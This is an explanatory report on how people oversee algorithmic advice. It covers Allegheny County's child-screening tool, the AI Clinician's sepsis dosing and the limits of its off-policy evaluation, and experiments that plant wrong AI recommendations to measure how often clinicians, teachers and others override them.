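The county still uses the tool in everyday screening, according to Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which was current in late October 2026. The developers replaced the first version in late 2018 and have updated the model since. It now predicts only whether a court will remove the child from home. The developers dropped the prediction of another report because a high risk of one did not necessarily mean serious abuse or neglect.

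The flag has become a default selection. Under the rules in the department's 2024 paper, the software selects "investigate" if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home. It selects "do not investigate" if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. In both cases the worker sees the name of the rule instead of a number. Supervisors can change the selection and regularly do. Because of the second default, a wrongly low score from a fault like the first one can now produce an explicit recommendation not to investigate.

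*The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), reports that a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against disabled people has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that the federal government is offering up to ten grants to agencies that want to try similar tools.

In 2024 the department said it planned to train new staff in how the tool works and to tell call workers when their overrides had improved or worsened decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the county adopted the tool, call workers never learned what happened to the families they had screened, so they had little chance to improve. This feedback will be hardest to give about families that nobody investigated, because of the selective-labels problem.

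## Sepsis dosing advice in intensive care

Sepsis is a severe infection that stops organs from working properly and can kill. The patient's blood pressure often drops, and intensive-care doctors try to restore it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can leave organs short of blood, while too much fluid can build up in the tissues and harm the organs. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, and doctors often prescribe quite different amounts for the same patient.

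A wrong dosing recommendation for sepsis is unusually hard to define because no record contains the correct amount of fluid for the next four hours, whereas a reviewer can look up whether a patient is allergic to codeine. Researchers have therefore tested dosing advice mainly on the records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment themselves.

The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour period. It was a research prototype, and newer models have other designs, but researchers still commonly test dosing advice the way they tested the AI Clinician.

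### How the AI Clinician learned from past patients

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over a series of decisions. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which would be dangerous with patients, so this one learned only from the records of 13,666 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. The *state* is the patient's condition during a step. An algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values of 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, and each group counts as one state. The *action* is the treatment during the step, which combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is none. The *reward* is given only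 at the end, and is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

The researchers then counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. From these counts, a program can calculate the value of an action, which is the average reward to expect if the best action follows at every later step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*′) + 0.99 × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

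Here *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the share of patients who moved from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*, and *R*(*s*′) is the reward for reaching *s*′. The sum covers all possible next states, and the maximum covers all actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. In each state, the AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest *Q*.

Because *Q* covers the whole course of treatment, the best action may make the next blood-pressure reading look worse. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend this choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics. They argue that doctors often give too much fluid to improve the readings, and that this reduces later survival.

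Rare actions can easily distort this kind of calculation. If three patients in some state received an unusual dose and all happened to survive, that dose would look perfect. The researchers therefore excluded any transition they had seen fewer than five times.

The researchers built 500 versions of the model and kept the one that scored most reliably on another 3,417 admissions at the same hospital. Those admissions were therefore part of the tuning, and the held-out evaluation set was 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On that set, the doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. If a share *m* of patients die, the average reward before discounting is 100 − 200*m*, so these values correspond to death rates of very roughly 22% and 8%. The actual in-hospital death rate was 16.4%. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave,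 and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a paper on how clinicians respond to the system, cites a similar estimate, a fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%. An improvement of this size would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed over the previous 10 to 15 years, so how the researchers obtained the estimate deserves a close look.

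### Estimating the effect of doses that patients did not receive

The held-out records show how patients fared under their doctors' doses, but the AI Clinician often recommended different doses. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how another would have performed. The missing data problem resembles the selective-labels problem in bail, except that every patient has an outcome, and the records lack only the outcome under a different treatment.

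The usual method is importance sampling. It relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and gives each patient a weight:

*w* = Π [*π*ₐ(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) ÷ *π*₀(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)]

For each step *t*, *π*ₐ is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received, and *π*₀ is the probability that doctors chose it in that state. Each patient's weight is the product of *π*ₐ/*π*₀ over all the steps, and the estimated value of the policy is the average of weight times reward. If doctors rarely choose an action that the new policy always chooses, the few patients who received it have large weights because they represent everyone else.

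Suppose doctors treat 100 patients in two steps. At each step, they give 20% of patients a high dose and 80% a low dose, while the AI always recommends the high dose. A patient who received the high dose twice has a weight of (1 ÷ 0.2) × (1 ÷ 0.2) = 25. A patient who received a low dose at either step has a weight of 0, because the AI would never have chosen a low dose.

| Doses received | Patients | Weight of each patient | Weight if the AI picks the high dose 99% of the time |
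|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 4 | 25 | 24.5 |
| One high, one low | 32 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Low, low | 64 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The result now depends on the outcomes of only four of the 100 patients. If three of them survived, the estimate is 25 × (300 − 100) ÷ 100 = 50, which corresponds to 75% survival. If one of those three had died, the estimate would be 0, or 50% survival.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by assuming that the AI policy takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. As the last column of the table shows, this gives every patient in the example some weight, but the same four still have 98% of the total.

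The problem gets worse with each step. If doctors choose the AI's action 80% of the time at every step, treatment matches the AI's policy for 64% of patients over two steps but only 5.5% over 13. With 50% agreement, it matches for about one patient in 8,000 over 13 steps.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues found the same problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), using a similar model trained on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, so they were not typical. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

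### The criticism and the replies

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, published their paper a few months before the AI Clinician appeared. They warned about the method in general, using models much like the AI Clinician as examples.

In one test, a standard version of importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving anyone fluid or vasopressors above the doctors' treatment, the trained model and random doses. Only untreated patients matched this policy, and they were the least ill. In theory, the weights correct for this by counting seriously ill patients who went untreated very heavily, but the records may contain almost no such patients.

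The same shortage of records can distort what a model learns. The model that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the model rated treatments that doctors almost never tried as better.

The definition of the states is another weak point. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, then repeated this from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. The states also have to include everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. If doctors give less fluid to patients who look swollen and the records don't mention swelling, the estimated effect of the dose will also reflect differences between the patients.

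As further, simpler evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI Clinician's. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar U-shaped curve when they plotted mortality against the distance from their own model's recommendations, but recommending random doses or no treatment also produced U-shaped curves. Sicker patients receive much larger doses and die more often, while most recommended doses are small by comparison. The distance from the recommendation therefore mostly reflects how large the dose was, and so how ill the patient was. Komorowski and colleagues divided doses into levels in the same way, so their curve is open to the same objection.

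Jeter and colleagues later criticised the AI Clinician, pointing out that a no-drug policy usually outscored the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that importance sampling tests such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They added that if the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their reply answers the concern about that bias well, but they accept that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score, and they leave open whether a few patients accounted for most of the importance sampling weight.

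They also replied that the AI Clinician recommends only fairly common treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This gives patients some protection against bizarre doses, but does less to make the evaluation reliable. An action that doctors choose 5% of the time produces a weight of about 20 for one step and 400 for two such steps, and in the other 237 states doctors had given the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

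As a further check, the researchers simulated 2.5 million patient stays using their transition counts. Under the doctors' policy, 22.47% of simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of real patients. The model reproduces the death rate under the doctors' doses, but this can't establish what would happen under different doses.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is very difficult. They describe the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and say it needs testing on new patients first.

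### Invented advice on a simulated ward

Off-policy evaluation scores the advice as though doctors always followed it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues studied what doctors do when they can refuse the advice (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers.

Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite, making 228 trials. Each patient was a mannequin with a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The physician examined the patient and chose doses for the next hour. A screen then displayed a recommendation. The physician could change the doses, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

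The physicians believed the advice came from an AI tool that had done well on past records, but the researchers had invented it. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust.

| | 152 safe recommendations | 76 unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
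| Physician asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Either of these | between 36% and 65% | 92% |

If stopping a recommendation counts as an override, the correct-override rate *h* was 83% and the mistaken-override rate *f* was 29%. Many of the mistaken overrides were probably harmless, because the physician's own dose may have been safe too.

The rise from 83% to 92% when requests for a senior opinion are included was not statistically significant. In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare the 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% excludes such requests, and physicians made many of them after safe recommendations. The comparison therefore makes the physicians look more selective than they were. They had also asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation.

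Asking for a second opinion can still protect patients, especially the patients of junior physicians, who asked for one in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for senior physicians. But it protects them only if a senior colleague is available and spots the error, and the experiment tested neither condition.

In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians agreed to allow an unsafe recommendation they had planned to stop. The other 36 kept their decision, though a few of them had presumably already accepted the advice.

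Physicians could also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence as the share of the distance to the recommended dose that a physician moved:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

For example, a physician who plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.18 has moved 16% of the way. By this measure, safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in influence. Because the unsafe advice was much further from the planned doses, the same proportion meant a larger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of these doses.

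The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. These 19 looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they looked back at the patient, the monitor or the chart no more than after safe advice. Perhaps they recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen. If so, having to choose first may have helped.

### Extreme errors and ordinary ones

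The unsafe recommendations were designed to be easy to recognise. One example was a large increase in vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The companion paper by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

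The same paper indicates how extreme the unsafe doses were. Before seeing any advice, the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data chose vasopressor doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 0.04. Their final doses were about 0.04 away from the safe recommendations but 0.30 away from the unsafe ones. A safe recommendation therefore looked like normal variation between doctors, while an unsafe one was about seven times as far away. An error of 0.05 could easily have passed for normal variation too, though it might also do less harm.

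Festor and colleagues accept that their choice of doses may have inflated the share that physicians stopped, so the 83% is best read as a figure for glaring errors. Physicians can do much worse in other settings. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a dermatology study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice from an AI.

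In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a real model that made its own mistakes. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar four-hour periods in past records and recommends whichever of 12 treatments was followed by the fewest deaths.

The recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' own decisions when tested by importance sampling on 6,928 held-out patients. The advantage was significantly smaller for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and for those where the model identified very different treatments as plausible. In both groups the estimate favoured the doctors, though not significantly. Doctors might most want advice in these cases, but the weaker results were not visible in the overall score.

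The researchers then gave complex cases based on real patients to 228 American critical-care physicians. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's output, and the top-rated treatments counted as optimal. Each physician received one of three kinds of advice and decided one case without advice.

| Physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
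|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of cases, while the recommendation itself was optimal in only 31.8%. Even if they chose optimally whenever the recommendation was optimal, they must have found an optimal treatment in about 36% of the other cases, since (56.3 − 31.8) ÷ (100 − 31.8) ≈ 0.36. But they did not do significantly better than physicians without advice, so the experiment does not establish that flawed advice is useful.

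Physicians were also not especially good at telling when the advice was bad. They chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they had seen the advice and 8.0% when they had not, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. It helped that they often adapted poor advice, for example by accepting the recommended fluid but changing the vasopressor. These adapted plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case.

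If a doctor changes half of a recommendation, a log would record an override, even though the advice may have shaped the decision. Hospitals that want to know how dosing advice affects treatment would have to record how far the final dose is from the recommended one and, ideally, what the doctor intended to give before seeing the recommendation.

### Whether explanations expose bad advice

Developers often propose adding explanations to help people catch errors. A doctor who can see why a system recommends a dose might notice that the reasons are poor and reject the dose.

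Physicians on the simulated ward saw four explanations together on the AI screen. One described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the model's estimate. Another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. A third listed the five most important inputs, and the fourth listed the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation. The explanations, like the advice, were invented, but they were of types that real systems use.

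Nagendran and colleagues found that the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data did not look significantly more at any of the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Explanations received an average of 94 glances with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings did not predict which explanations they looked at.

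This is only weak evidence against explanations. Every physician saw them, so we can't tell from the study how many unsafe doses physicians would have stopped without them. The explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a careful reader would have found no new clue in the unsafe version. A real system's explanation might change with its recommendation.

The earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues did have a comparison group. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for written sepsis cases with no advice, with other doctors' doses, with an AI recommendation, or with an AI recommendation explained by a list of its most important inputs. The recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without the explanation and 85 ml with it, and vasopressor doses by 0.05 either way, so the explanation made no substantial difference. Some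 doctors commented that the listed inputs seemed physiologically implausible, but they were not noticeably less likely to follow the advice. The researchers had no reference answers, so they could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether explanations helped them reject bad doses.

Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did have reference answers. Five experts scored antidepressants for a set of invented patients, and the researchers showed clinicians either the best or the worst choice as the recommendation, with different forms of explanation. Nagendran and colleagues report that the explanations did not stop clinicians from following the bad recommendations. They also cite an experiment with people outside medicine in which explanations made advice more influential, and poor explanations did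 so as much as good ones. Participants may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

An explanation can also increase overrides without improving them. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people whether to override an AI system's predictions, based on short biographies, of whether someone was a teacher or a professor. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary by Gallaga, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", than when it highlighted words related to the job. The participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate. An explanation that affects *h* and *f* in this way makes people more suspicious of the system but doesn't help them find its errors.

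By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) found that people without medical training who read radiology reports gave correct final answers more often when the AI's predictions came with explanations. The explanations may have exposed wrong predictions, persuaded people to accept right ones, or helped them understand a difficult report.

Explanations seem most likely to expose an error when they contain something the reader can check. If a system recommends more fluid because of a low blood-pressure reading, a doctor can check that reading on the monitor. A list of influential inputs gives the doctor much less to check, because the same inputs may matter for a good dose and a bad one.

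### Tests at the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers began testing it on current patients in British hospitals. The Health Research Authority's summary of *AI Clinician XP1* describes a first stage in shadow mode at two NHS trusts. Off-duty intensive-care doctors assessed the recommendations, according to Veeva's registry entry for a follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2*.

The original model used some laboratory values that doctors would not yet have had when they chose a dose. Running the software on live records shows which data arrive in time and whether a model trained on American patients from 2001 to 2012 gives sensible advice about British patients today.

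The plan for the follow-up study was to run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. According to the Health Research Authority, the aim of showing clinicians the advice is to test whether they find it acceptable and whether the technology works, in preparation for later clinical trials. A study of this kind cannot show whether the advice saves lives.

Evidence on that question was still missing in October 2026. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that existing evaluations had tested either the AI's output alone or whether clinicians accepted it, regardless of its quality. Researchers continue to develop new dosing policies from old records, as in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026), which covers another group of drugs.

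The nearest thing to a bedside trial from 2026 tested feedback on sepsis care, not doses. Clinical Trials Arena reports that physicians in the trial treated 301 patients, and that a random group of the physicians received feedback from an AI tool made by Clariyon. Compliance with SEP-1, an American standard for sepsis care, was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it. The tool had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days or on admissions to intensive care.

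The trial was too small to provide much evidence about deaths. Researchers would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 15%. They would need more if they randomised by physician or hospital. Good results on past records are a poor substitute for a trial this large. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that had performed well on such records but made patients' outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

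## Experiments that give people wrong recommendations on purpose

In Allegheny County, researchers had to work out afterwards which scores had been wrong, and the families with wrong scores already differed from the rest. Inserting errors on purpose avoids both problems. Researchers take cases with known answers and make the system recommend a wrong action in some of them. They can then directly measure the correct-override rate *h*, which is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and the mistaken-override rate *f*, which is the share of correct recommendations that people reject.

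These experiments use recordings, written cases or games, because a deliberately wrong diagnosis could harm a real patient. The researchers must choose how often the system errs and how obvious its errors are. Both choices affect *h*. For example, the glaring overdoses on the simulated sepsis ward probably affected it.

### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a good system starts to fail. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

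The researchers told participants that the AI had scored 96% in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand. Nine of the first ten answers were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the participants also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so the recordings had not become harder.

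In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, and participants who rejected it gave the right one. The 58% is therefore also the correct-override rate *h*. Automation bias doesn't account for all of the other 42%, because participants would have misjudged some recordings even without advice.

Participants also did not do especially well when the system was good. They scored 81% in the first block, where following all of the AI's answers would have given 90%. Putting 81% into the formula for final accuracy gives an *f* between about 10% and 21%, depending on how many participants caught the AI's single error. In the second and third blocks, participants caught some of the AI's errors and adopted others, so they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided.

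Few participants realised that the system was failing. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the system without prompting, and 18 reported one when the researchers asked whether it had changed. Participants' confidence in their own answers had dropped significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system, perhaps because of the 96% figure.

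A real fault might be subtler than a collapse to 0%, or come and go. But a hospital can detect one much more easily by regularly running the system on stored recordings with known answers than by relying on a doctor's impression. On 40 recordings, a system that is 96% accurate would make about two errors, and one that is 60% accurate would make about 16. This test would still miss a fault in how the system receives live data, like the one in Allegheny County.

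### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers often suggest making people commit to an answer before they see the system's, which psychologists call a form of cognitive forcing. They hope that a doctor who has already examined the evidence will treat the advice as a second opinion rather than a starting point.

Earlier experiments gave some support to having people decide before they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support made people less accurate, particularly when they received it before making their own judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing designs, one of which had people decide first, reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply showing explanations.

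Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In the formula, *h* and *f* both rose, so the net effect depends on how often the system is right.

The heart-sound experiment is evidence against the idea that deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps. Half of the participants classified each sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and change their minds. The others saw the AI's answer first. Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where it should have helped most, participants who decided first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others.

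That suggests the benefit of deciding first is unreliable, but does not establish that deciding first is harmful. The effect of the order varied significantly between blocks, but with only 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point difference in the last block has a 95% interval from about −2 to 27. Participants who decided first sometimes abandoned a correct answer, perhaps because a system with a reported accuracy of 96% contradicted them and they concluded that they had misheard. Replaying a faint murmur may not resolve that doubt, whereas someone judging a defendant can reread the evidence.

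*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar loss among people reading X-rays, all of whom decided before seeing the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. At those rates, the feedback would improve the whole group's accuracy if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, and the students' accuracy if it was right more than about 42% of the time. Most systems in use should easily exceed both thresholds. Because nobody saw the feedback before deciding, the experiment can't show whether deciding first limited the loss.

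Schlicker and colleagues say that asking doctors for an initial decision may also preserve their skills, though it takes extra time.

### Errors in a language model's diagnoses

Language models explain their answers fluently, which might make their errors harder to reject. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

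Reviewers scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger. Half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice, so if the errors did harm only in the cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Physicians could also ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% in each group consulted it. If the errors harmed only the physicians who consulted it, their loss in the flawed cases was around 40 points. These calculations are rough, but they show how much an average over all cases can understate the effect of one bad recommendation.

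In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the trial had found the ordinary effect of bad information. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion will also make worse diagnoses. On this view, the trial's result is evidence of automation bias only if the same error would have done less harm from another source.

The trial can't settle this because all the advice came from ChatGPT. It also had no group without advice. The comparison group received good recommendations, which may have improved its performance, so the errors may account for only part of the 14-point difference.

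### The same error from a person

Testing whether the source of wrong advice matters requires showing people identical advice and changing only its supposed source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with physicians who read chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever source they believed it came from, although radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about such research, describes physicians' failure to filter out inaccurate advice as the main concern.

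*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also found that the source of a recommendation had little effect in a military experiment. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often when the recommendation came from an algorithm than when it came from a human analyst.

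Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that the stated source of a recommendation can matter. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too generous in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

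Silicon Canals gives the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair one:

| The mark of 5 was | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 points | 1.584 points |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.930 points | 1.813 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. The difference was 0.2 points before adjustment and 0.3 after. The 22% increase reported in *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's summary of the study, is based on the adjusted figure. There was no detectable difference for generous marks.

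Teachers stayed well short of the fair mark even when they believed a colleague had set the harsh one, so that part of the error has nothing to do with automation. Some of it may not be deference either. Teachers might give fewer than 8 points for four correct answers anyway, and the experiment can't rule this out because every teacher saw a suggested mark. The higher error on generous marks may also come from a reluctance to give any pupil 2 out of 10.

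Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Teachers generally rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, but the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. They gave these ratings after entering their own mark, so a teacher who had just accepted a harsh mark had a reason to rate its source highly.

Monash Business School adds that younger, more highly qualified and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The effect of the AI label was statistically significant in those groups and not in others, but the confidence intervals of some groups overlap, so the difference between groups is not established. The label influenced the teachers as a whole even though, on average, they were unwilling to let AI grade their pupils.

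Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be mostly right about the cause. People also give too much weight to wrong advice from humans, and the AI label made a detectable difference in only one version of one of these experiments. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a language model's errors still needs *h* to be high, because a low *h* lets errors through whatever its cause. Unlike a mistaken colleague, a single model can also give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

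### Why the measured rates range from 4% to 80%

Other experiments have found much higher and much lower rates of following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the highest rates. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

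Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and a ball. They could consult a chatbot that was secretly instructed to give a right or a wrong answer. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove this pattern. Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, so these averages understate its effect on those who used it, as does the 14-point figure from the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

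At the other extreme, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation-bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI. The researchers used a working model that happened to do badly on about half the images, so its errors were real rather than planted.

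An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. A case counted as automation bias if an expert was right at first, saw a wrong AI estimate and then gave a wrong answer. This happened 38 times. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that counting only overturned correct judgements separates automation bias from other biases.

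The definition is reasonable, but the 7% comes from dividing the 38 cases by all 560 estimates that the experts made with AI help. Automation bias was impossible in many of those, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, and the experts were initially right about 80% of the time on those. They would have started with 112 correct judgements and changed 34% of them to wrong ones.

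The West Point figure has the same problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds and the public in 9.0%, but the advice was right in about half of those rounds. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as knowledge of AI and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

| Participants | Result counted | Out of | Rate |
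|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Switched to a wrong recommendation | All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% |
| Cadets | Switched to a wrong recommendation | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% |
| Pathology experts | Right answer replaced by a wrong one | All estimates with AI help | 7% |
| Heart-sound participants, last block | Wrong final answer | Recordings with a wrong AI answer | 42% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong final rating | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 54.5% |
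| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong final rating | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 80.2% |

A second reason the last three rates are higher is that they include errors people would have made without any advice, which the first three leave out. No single correction would make all six rates comparable.

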